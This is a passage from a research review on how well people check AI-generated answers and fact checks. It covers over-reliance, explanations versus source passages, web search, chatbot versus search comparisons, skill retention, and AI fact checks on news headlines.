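The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to do this for fact-checking. In their online experiment, lay participants judged statements while seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They fell short mainly because they put too much weight on their own information, not because they trusted the AI too little.

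In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the best design let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to people. It did better than the AI alone, and showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The researchers tested five designs in a second round, and accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction for each one.

That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than using the model alone. This estimate is also a calculation. It assumes people would respond to a given probability as they did in the experiment. Participants saw a number and no written argument,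 so the estimate can't show how a persuasive explanation would affect them.

### Why people may respond differently to a better model

A better model's remaining errors may be harder to catch, which would lower w. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* with seven models, using three smaller language models as stand-ins for human readers. On a set of exam questions, OLMo2-7B was right 56% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 83%. When the readers had recognised a wrong answer as wrong before seeing any justification, they still rejected it 84% of the time after reading OLMo2-7B's justification, but only 28% of the time after reading DeepSeek-V3's.

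Llama 4 Maverick was one exception. It got 90% of a set of competition maths problems right, and the readers still caught about four fifths of its errors. The evidence about people is also thin. Zhu and colleagues compared the stand-ins with 19 students on 40 maths problems and found moderate agreement, but did not run the comparison on factual questions.

A fall in w would lower average accuracy only slightly. At p = 0.95, if checkers caught only 10% of wrong verdicts instead of 35%, their calculated accuracy would drop from 84% to 83%, but the number of accepted errors per 1,000 claims would rise from 32 to 45. Even if they caught none, they would be right about 83% of the time, compared with the 78% calculated for passages.

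The average depends much more on c. If people learned to trust the better model and accepted 97% of its right verdicts, their accuracy would be about 93%, even if they caught only 10% of its errors. In the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who trusted an AI system more rejected less of its good advice and accepted more of its bad advice. These are correlations, but they suggest that a good track record could raise overall accuracy while making people less likely to catch the remaining errors.

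People may also stop making an effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model in which more accurate AI gives people less reason to think for themselves. It tests the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. In the formula, p went up, but c and w fell by enough to lower A. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of their own information.

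Rare errors are hard to notice, even for people trying to find them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when 10% of the images contained one. Seeing an error may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising an AI agent that wrote code. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but a model that seldom fails visibly would give its users few such reminders to stay alert.

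### Whether the answer is cheap to check

When a model is usually right, people have less reason to make the effort to check its answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people as weighing that effort against the benefits of checking. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if checking the answer with it takes less work than doing the task alone.

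Fok and Weld make a similar argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. Their main example is an AI system that says a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long time, but tracing one takes seconds, and a person who has traced it knows the answer is right without trusting the AI. By contrast, an AI system might judge whether a film review is positive and highlight the phrases it relied on. The highlighted praise may be real, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether it ends in disappointment.

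A valid path through the maze shows that there is a way out, but if the path runs through a wall, there may still be another way out. The explanation a person needs also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

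Fok and Weld count simple factual questions among the favourable cases if the answer comes with a passage from a trusted source. To check where Einstein was born, a person can read one highlighted sentence. The claims in the 2023 experiment were harder to check because each needed at least two sentences of evidence. Some of ChatGPT's answers also had the one-way problem. When it said that the passages did not support the claim of eleven Bee Gees tours, a checker could confirm this only by reading all ten paragraphs for tours it had missed. Adding ChatGPT's explanation to the passages made checking no faster, and there was no sign that it helped people catch ChatGPT's errors, which fits Fok and Weld's argument.

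Palod and colleagues gave exam problems to people who knew some science but not enough to solve them or check the AI's answers, half of which were wrong. As Fok and Weld would predict, an explanation defending the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, while the published figures imply that rejection of wrong answers fell from about 47% to 42%.

Participants did better when they saw arguments for and against the answer, accepting about 68% of right answers and rejecting 53% of wrong ones. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, unless the opposing arguments pointed to steps that participants could check. However, overall accuracy rose only from 54% to 60%, and with 25 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

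Making checking easier may not make it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They seem to have used the display to save time.

*AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over people working alone in studies where the AI explained itself. This need not contradict Fok and Weld, because people also make such gains by simply agreeing more often with a stronger AI. Fok and Weld set out to explain when a team outperforms the AI itself, which agreement alone cannot achieve.

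Fok and Weld also question whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge people by whether they rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right, given what they know beforehand. By that standard, a checker who doesn't know the subject should often accept a 95% accurate model's verdict without reading the explanation. The checker would then be right 95% of the time, compared with the 84% calculated from the 2023 responses. But this works only if the model is that accurate on the kind of claim being checked, and someone typing a claim into a chatbot usually can't know that.

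## Later comparisons with reading the source or searching oneself

Most later experiments had more participants than the 2023 one, and some compared a model's help with a live web search. Their results on accuracy conflict. In one experiment, participants were slightly less accurate with AI help than with the source text. In others, they were about as accurate with AI help as with web search, and in another they were much more accurate with AI help than with web search.

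### Checking answers against an article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, studied a task common in research and law. An AI system reads documents and fills in a table of facts, and a person then checks whether each entry matches its document. The study recruited 162 lay participants through Prolific, all in the United States, to do the checking. Each judged 15 answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. The answers gave the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

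GPT-OSS:20B, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote the answers. It made no mistakes, so the researchers also asked it for "plausible but incorrect answers" and used these for 30% of the answers people saw. The main finding of one article was that leaving out food for predators cut predation on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22% and more than doubled the number of chicks per hen. The false answer reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. The researchers edited the false answers to match the correct ones in format and detail, so that nobody could spot them by style.

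One group of 54 people could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an explanation that GPT-OSS:20B wrote with access to the full article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
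| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The differences in speed and acceptance are far larger than chance would produce. The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The times cover only correct judgements.

The last two rows follow from the rows above them. Let c again be accuracy on right answers and w accuracy on wrong ones. With 70% of the answers right, overall accuracy is 0.7c + 0.3w. People accept a fraction c of the right answers and 1 − w of the wrong ones, so the acceptance rate is 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w). Overall accuracy minus the acceptance rate is therefore 0.6w − 0.3. In the explanation group this difference is 80.8 − 86.5, or −5.7 percentage points, so w is about 0.40.

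Irons and colleagues' published comparisons for wrong answers alone fit these figures. People with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than people with the article (by 1.2 standard deviations) or the passages (by 1.8). The calculated gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points would imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, which is plausible when each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

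Out of 100 answers, then, people with explanations would accept 18 of the 30 wrong ones and reject one of the 70 right ones. People with passages would accept 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones. The totals are similar, at 19 and 17 mistakes, but the explanations group would leave three times as many errors in the finished table. The passages group erred more often by rejecting right answers, which is under-reliance. Irons and colleagues speculate that people tended to reject an answer when three paragraphs weren't enough to settle whether it was right.

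Most of the harm came from the more complicated answers, which drew on several parts of the article. On these, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article and accepted far more of the answers they saw. People with passages also scored lower than people with the article, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. For the location and the technology, which were short and simple, the kind of help made no difference to accuracy. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense because a reader can find "Scotland" in an article within seconds, while confirming a list of threats means reading most of the text, so people are more tempted to accept the model's answer without checking.

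The study's design probably made the explanations more misleading than they needed to be. The researchers told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether the answer was right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. So people thought they were reading an independent check when the same model was defending its own answer. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The 40% therefore includes both errors that the model defended and errors that it pointed out, and people probably caught fewer than 40% of the errors it defended. A model asked to check the answers would have pointed out more errors, and people would probably have caught more.

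People who read the explanations trusted them no more than other people trusted the article or the passages. But they rated the AI system that had supplied the answers 5.4 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passages group, although the system was equally accurate for everyone. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who had accepted most of the answers concluded that the system must be good.

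The task was simpler than most fact-checking. People had to decide whether an answer matched a given article, so they did not need to find a source or judge whether it was reliable. The researchers also excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting material, so the results describe people who looked at the evidence, which many users of such a tool might not do.

### Searching the web can backfire

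A person who starts from a search engine may not find the right document. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on popular news articles, most published only two or three days earlier. Professional fact-checkers from leading American outlets decided which articles were true and which were false or misleading. Lay participants then judged the articles, with or without encouragement to search online.

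In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to call a false article true, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points. In one experiment, people judged a false article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

In the fifth experiment, the researchers used a browser extension to record what Google returned. When people searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% for true articles. The rise in false belief was concentrated among people who saw low-quality results. People whose results came only from very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. Since people's queries affect what they see,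 these comparisons don't prove that the low-quality results caused the false beliefs.

The wording of the query strongly affected the results. About 9% of queries copied the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned unreliable sites, but 63% of searches for "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so a search for it mostly finds publishers who share the article's view. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a *data void*.

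Searching also raised belief in true articles. In the two experiments that compared separate groups of people, belief in true articles rose by 7.2 and 15 points, slightly more than belief in false ones, so discernment improved by about 1.5 and 4 points. In the three that compared the same people before and after searching, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, and discernment fell by 2 to 5 points.

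When Aslett and colleagues repeated one experiment with the same articles three to six months later, searching still raised belief in the false ones by 6.6 points. This suggests that the effect did not arise only because the articles were too new for anyone to have debunked them. Many false stories are never fact-checked. Searching does help in some cases. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people who watched misleading videos rated them as less credible after searching the internet.

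### Chatbots against live search

If searching can mislead people, a chatbot might do better than a search engine simply because searching works poorly. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, compared the two in a trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited 1,147 UK residents online and asked how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), and rated the statements again.

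Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.02 (plausible range −0.09 to 0.13), and that whole range fell within what the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The result held for each of the three families of models. Chatbot users took an average of 17.9 minutes for the two topics and search users took 19.8, a much smaller time saving than in the 2023 experiment.

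The chatbots lacked web search, which current ones usually have. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a public summary of the trial, also warns that the pattern could change with new models.

American results are similar. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people in two nationally representative samples to use ChatGPT, Google or nothing while they answered questions about crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than Google users. Before California's November 2024 referendums, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some voters an ordinary digital voter guide and others a chatbot with access to the official guide. The chatbot group answered in-depth questions better and was less overconfident. This chatbot drew on a single trustworthy document, which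 removed the problem of choosing between sources.

One experiment found a clear advantage for AI help over searching. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system of the same name on 961 lay adults in the United States. The system searches the web, looks for existing rulings by professional fact-checkers, and uses an open OpenAI model to combine the findings. One group received a summary with a verdict and its sources. A second explored the evidence with Althea's guidance, choosing what to look at next and giving their own views along the way. A third searched for themselves, and a fourth read unrelated news. Everyone judged claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, both right after the task and about ten days later.

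| Group | Accuracy straight after the task | Accuracy ten days later, on new claims without Althea |
|---|---|---|
| Althea's summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Straight after the task, people who had used Althea were about 11 points more accurate than people who had searched. The gains were largest on claims people found hard. For example, one true claim was that the language-learning app Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. Before getting any help, 38% of participants judged it correctly, and 93% did after reading Althea's summary.

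Guided exploration was meant to leave the conclusion to the user, but it worked about as well as the summary, probably because users could still learn the answer without working it out. In a sample conversation about the Duolingo claim, Althea showed the user that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated it true, and gave its own provisional decision after the user commented on the source.

### Why the results differ

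The most important difference between these experiments is how often the AI was wrong. Churina and colleagues later listed Althea's verdicts on ten of their claims, and all ten were correct. Professional fact-checkers had already ruled on nearly every claim in the experiment, and Althea searched for those rulings. Its users therefore had very few wrong verdicts to accept. In the CSIRO experiment, 30% of the answers were wrong, and in the 2023 experiment ChatGPT got 22% of the claims wrong.

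Based on the formula for overall accuracy and the conditional accuracies calculated from the CSIRO experiment, explanations would lead to higher accuracy than passages once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and higher accuracy than the full article above about 82%. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did in the experiment, accuracy would be about 95% with explanations, 90% with the article and 84% with passages.

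Althea's users would have been only as accurate as the search group if Althea had been right on about 77% of the claims, assuming they caught 35 to 40% of its wrong verdicts, as people did in the other two experiments. This is a rougher calculation, and the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but these break-even points are close to those from the 2023 data.

| Experiment | AI answers that were right | Calculated break-even point | Observed lead of AI help |
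|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues, against passages | 70% | 74% | −2 points |
| 2023 experiment, against passages | 78% | 70–74% | +1 point |
| Churina and colleagues, against own search | 10 of 10 listed claims | about 77% | +11 points |

The table is not an independent test of the formula because the break-even points come from the same data as the observed leads and partly reflect them. It does show that the experiments can produce different results for average accuracy even if people follow wrong answers at similar rates in all of them.

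A checker who already has the right document gains less from a model than one who has to search for evidence. In the CSIRO experiment, people with an article that contained the answer scored 86%. Althea's comparison group had to find its own evidence and scored 73%.

Even so, the search group in the Althea experiment did better than the group that read unrelated news, whereas searching raised false belief in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. Differences in the claims tested probably explain much of this contrast. Someone who looked up a claim that Snopes had already checked could find the ruling, while a search about a two-day-old article could turn up other sites repeating the story.

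The Althea comparison with search is also less reliable than the comparisons among the other groups. Churina and colleagues randomly assigned the first 640 participants to the summary, guided exploration or unrelated news. They recruited the 321 people in the search group later, so this group may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The researchers also told the search group to use any websites or tools they normally would, which could include ChatGPT. In the researchers' earlier interviews, people checking claims on their own had often turned to chatbots. The 11-point lead is therefore a lead over people's usual ways of checking claims, which may have included AI for some of them.

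The political trials tested verification less directly. A person in the UK trial might have asked a chatbot about immigration in general and then rated a specific statement that never came up. The answers probably affected that rating less than a verdict on the statement would have. This could hide both the benefit of correct verdicts and the harm of wrong ones. The trial is therefore good evidence about ordinary research on a topic, but not about whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes.

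### What remains when the tool is gone

After ten days, Churina and colleagues tested whether people who had checked claims with AI had learned the answers, and whether they had also learned how to check new claims. Nobody had access to Althea during the test.

People had mostly forgotten the answers. Accuracy on claims from the first session fell from 85 to 58% in the summary group and from 84 to 58% in the guided group. It fell from 58 to 49% among people who had read unrelated news, so Althea's users were now only eight or nine points more accurate on claims it had helped them check.

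On new claims, the summary group (60.8%) and the guided group (58.7%) scored no higher than the unrelated-news group (61.4%). This is the most reliable comparison in the follow-up, because the three groups were randomly assigned and between 67 and 75% of each came back. One session with Althea did not noticeably make people better at checking claims, and there was no clear sign that it made them worse. For the summary group, though, the data are consistent with a true difference of about eight points in either direction.

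The search group's score of 77.1% on the same new claims is striking but harder to interpret. Churina and colleagues argue that people learn more from doing the work themselves, which fits a large body of research on learning. But only 45.8% of the search group returned for the second session, and those who did may have been better at the task to begin with.

The researchers checked whether dropout could explain the search group's advantage. People who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session and those who didn't had scored 71.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets of people were similar in age, sex and politics, though those who returned were somewhat better educated and had higher incomes. The researchers then considered a worst case, in which the search group's extra dropouts would all have scored below those who returned, and adjusted for it by removing roughly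 the top third of the search group's scores. This lowered the group's average to between 63 and 67%, depending on the comparison group. The average was still four to five points above that of each other group, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. For the advantage to disappear entirely, the people who dropped out would have had to average between 43 and 48% on the new claims.

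These checks make it unlikely that dropout explains the whole gap, but they can't account for the later recruitment. Returning members of the search group also scored slightly higher on the test without search (77.1%) than they had on the one with it (75.8%), on claims that the other groups got right only about 60% of the time. A few minutes of practice seems unlikely to explain such a high score. The study was online, and the researchers kept no record of what the search group consulted, so some people may have looked up the new claims too. A new experiment that randomly assigned people to search or use AI, and recorded what they did at the follow-up, could settle the question.

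More worryingly, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports that people became worse at spotting fakes after using AI. Sixty-seven lay participants took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that their system got wrong, and the chatbot tried to persuade people of the right answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 points during the conversations.

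Accuracy on the new items that followed the conversations was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from people missing more of the fake items. They recognised real news as well as before. One participant said of the chatbot's checking, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process."

But people also judged items at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot. Their performance on these items, which is the better measure of lasting skill, fell by only 6.8 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness within the session may explain part of the larger decline. They also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so they can't rule out that people lost interest in a 40-minute exercise by the third time. The Althea experiment had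 such a group and found no clear loss of skill, but it tested only one session of AI use.

Chatbots that ask questions might teach more than those that give answers. In the study by Rani and colleagues, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did worse on fake items during the conversation and better on them afterwards. This was one of many correlations the researchers examined, and the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.047). The Althea study tested a similar idea by randomly assigning some people to guided exploration. Ten days later, that group still reported using more checking steps than the others but was no more accurate.

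People can also complete the steps of checking a claim without thinking about it. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in three countries in which a chatbot led people through five steps for checking an image and its caption. One American participant was checking a claim that over 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania. The chatbot asked what the picture showed, and the participant answered, "I believe that was a good topic." The chatbot replied "Aha! Gotcha" and moved to the next step. It later explained that the picture came from a 2020 parade in Ohio.

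## Experiments with AI fact checks on news headlines

In most of the experiments so far, people had set out to check a claim. On social media, a fact check can also appear under a post that someone is only scrolling past. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested how such checks would affect people's beliefs if an early version of ChatGPT wrote them. ChatGPT labeled nearly all the false headlines as false, but people who saw its checks became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Experiments with newer models have had better results.

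### ChatGPT's checks on 40 headlines

The experiment used 40 real headlines about American politics, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. In January 2023, the researchers gave each headline to ChatGPT and asked, "Do you think that this is likely to be true?" The version they used, based on GPT-3.5, could not search the web.

The participants were 2,159 lay people in the United States. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Each half was split into four groups. A control group saw only the headlines, a second group always saw ChatGPT's answer below the headline, a third could choose to see it, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people. Discernment here is the percentage of true headlines that people believed, or would share, minus the percentage of false ones.

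| What people saw | Change in belief discernment, against control (plausible range) | Change in sharing discernment, against control (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's checks, always | −4.5 points (−10.0 to +0.9) | −0.4 (−3.9 to +3.1) |
| ChatGPT's checks, on request | −0.3 (−5.5 to +5.0) | −0.7 (−4.2 to +2.9) |
| Human-written checks | +18.1 (+12.0 to +24.0) | +9.0 (+4.9 to +13.3) |

The 4.5-point drop could be due to chance, but the range of plausible effects includes at most a very small benefit. DeVerna and colleagues had predicted a benefit in their preregistration, the plan they filed before collecting data.

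The comparison with human-written checks is less reliable. The researchers added that group in 2024, a year after the others, because the journal's reviewers asked for it. The checks also weren't written by professionals under ordinary conditions, and one of the researchers wrote those for the true headlines. All of the checks were correct, opened with a plain verdict and described the publisher's reputation. The result therefore shows what clear and correct checks can do, but not whether people respond better to human authors.

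### Why catching falsehoods did not help

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. If "unsure" counts as wrong, its accuracy was about 52%, according to a reanalysis of the data in *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

ChatGPT seems to have judged many headlines by how plausible they sounded. One false headline, from a satirical site, said that Trump was suing his grandchildren for breaking non-disclosure agreements they had signed as infants. ChatGPT called this highly unlikely because infants can't legally sign contracts. This reasoning exposes satire but can't confirm that an ordinary event took place. The true headlines were also more recent, so they were less likely to be in ChatGPT's training data.

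The next table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's checks with the control group. The changes in belief are the researchers' estimates, adjusted for age and education. The last column is calculated and shows how much each row adds to the average for the 20 true or 20 false headlines.

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in belief (points) | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
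| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | +1.0 |

On average, belief in true headlines fell by 0.9 points and belief in false ones rose by 3.6, together accounting for the 4.5-point drop in discernment. Without the adjustment, belief fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT called a true headline false and rose by 9.12 points when it was unsure about a false one. Those were the only two significant changes in belief in the paper's main analysis.

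People who saw ChatGPT correctly call false headlines false believed them no less often than the control group did, so there was no gain on false headlines for its mistakes on true ones to cancel out. Even the human-written checks lowered belief in false headlines by only about 2 points. They improved discernment mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points.

Most of the possible benefit lay in the true headlines, where ChatGPT did badly. If each of its correct verdicts had changed belief as much as a human-written check did, its three correct verdicts on true headlines would have added 3 × 15.6, or about 47 points. Its four wrong ones would have subtracted 4 × 12.75, or 51 points. These totals nearly cancel, so after averaging over 20 headlines and counting the small changes on false headlines, discernment would have risen by only about one point.

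ChatGPT's answers still contained useful information. Of the 15 headlines it was unsure about, 13 were true. Someone who believed every headline that ChatGPT did not call false would have believed 16 true ones and 2 false ones, for a discernment of 70 points. Discernment was about 39 points in the control group and about 57 among people with human-written checks. But participants had no way of knowing that most of the headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true.

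Making ChatGPT choose between "true" and "false" did not solve the problem. When the researchers limited GPT-3.5 to those two answers in 2024, it still identified 18 of the false headlines correctly, but it now called 13 of the 20 true ones false.

### People who chose to see the checks

People who could choose whether to open ChatGPT's checks did so for slightly more than half of the headlines on average, and about equally often for true and false ones. About half of these people opened nearly all of the checks (36.7 out of 40 on average), and the rest opened an average of 7.5.

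When ChatGPT correctly called a false headline false, people who opened its check were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. Most of this gap probably came from existing differences between the two groups, because belief in the same headlines barely changed among people who always saw the checks. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some people who opened checks had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation, or wanted to see if the AI was wrong.

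People who chose to open ChatGPT's fact checks were 17 points less likely than those who didn't to believe true headlines that it called false. Belief fell by a similar amount, 12.75 points, among people who were shown the checks without a choice, so the wrong verdicts probably caused some of the difference. People who opened the checks were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines, whatever the verdict.

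How the study screened participants may have contributed to these gaps. The study told people to expect a headline saying that the sky is yellow and to answer "Yes" when asked whether they believed it or would share it. It excluded those who failed this test, who made up between 50 and 67% of people, depending on the group. But anyone who answered "Yes" to everything would have passed, and would also have opened every check and said they believed or would share every headline, including the false ones. If many participants did this, the experiment would have underestimated how much checks reduce belief in false headlines.

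### Newer models with web search

DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment was "now outdated" (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*). The closest test of a newer model is He, Horne and Nevo's *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 with live web search. In two experiments, 705 Americans each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again.

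The chatbots began each fact check with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. They correctly labelled 80 to 91% of true headlines and 85 to 91% of false ones, depending on the experiment and the chatbot's sources. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
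| True, unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Wrong verdicts on false headlines swayed people somewhat less. Because most verdicts were right, the overall effect was clearly good. These figures imply that the gap between trust in true and false headlines widened by more than one point, even at the lowest accuracy in each range and with every "unverifiable" counted as a wrong verdict.

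The model's greater accuracy explains part of the improvement since 2023, but not all of it. Based on the same figures, the gap would have widened by only about 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.9 in the second if these people had received the mix of verdicts that ChatGPT gave in 2023 and responded to each kind as they did here. Trust in false headlines fell when GPT-5.1 called them false, whereas in the earlier experiment even correct human-written checks hardly changed belief in them.

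He and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from web search, more recent headlines, and a live conversation instead of a fixed answer. The way they measured the change may also matter. Participants rated each headline before and after getting a verdict, and some may have changed their rating because they thought they were expected to. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so the experiments can't show how much of the change came from this.

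The chatbots also had an advantage they would lack with a new rumour. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, and the chatbots were told to cite such sites where possible, so the answer was often already available, as it was with Althea. Good evidence seems to matter more than model capability, since Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that extra reasoning added little to accuracy.

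In a second experiment with similar results, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026, *@Grok Is This True?*) showed 1,592 Americans fact checks by Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that answer questions on the social network X. The checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in earlier studies, even though the chatbots' public accounts agreed with human fact-checkers less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

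### When the model is unsure

In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, an "unsure" verdict from ChatGPT made people more likely to believe false headlines, and about 10 points more willing to share them. This result rests on just two headlines. One claimed that a group called Blacks 4 Trump had used blackface to pretend it had Black members. ChatGPT said it couldn't verify the claim, then added that if it was true, the group would probably face strong condemnation. ChatGPT gave most of the other false headlines a clear "unlikely", so people may have taken the lack of one as evidence for the story.

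GPT-5.1's "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments. In the first, they also lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, about two thirds as much as "false" verdicts did. In the second, trust in true headlines rose slightly. GPT-5.1 gave few such verdicts, so these averages are imprecise.

The harm therefore depends on how people interpret an "unsure" verdict. Those who think it means a story might be true become more likely to believe false stories, while those who take it as a warning become less likely to believe true ones. A model that hedges more often will not necessarily mislead people less.

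### Whether people know that AI wrote the check

The participants who saw ChatGPT's checks in 2023 knew where they came from, while those who saw human-written checks were told only that they would get fact-checking information. Distrust of AI could explain part of the difference between these groups, though later evidence makes this less likely. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three experiments with 3,978 people, who read fact checks presented as either human-written or AI-assisted. The checks improved discernment under both labels, even among people who did not already view AI positively. In some cases, the AI label also made Republicans see less political bias in the checks.

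Crediting fact checks to AI may make them more effective with people who distrust fact-checkers. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing real statements by Trump, most of them false. Labels credited to AI reduced reactions, comments and reposts on false posts more reliably than labels credited to independent fact-checkers. But the effects were small. Across all types of label, engagement with misleading posts fell by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%.

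*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) also found that people across the political spectrum followed an AI's assessment. Its 1,000 participants rated 21 political headlines, and those who saw ChatGPT's assessments gave the highest ratings to headlines it labeled accurate and the lowest to those it labeled inaccurate. But the analysis grouped headlines by political leaning, not by whether they were true, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT left people better informed.

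A chatbot's political image can matter more than the fact that it is an AI. When Renault and colleagues told people that a check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. In experiments by He and colleagues, the chatbots had left-leaning or right-leaning sources and personas. Most people noticed the slant, but it made little difference to how far they followed the verdicts. In the first experiment, however, people's trust in true headlines that favoured the other political side rose less if the chatbot also seemed to be on that side.

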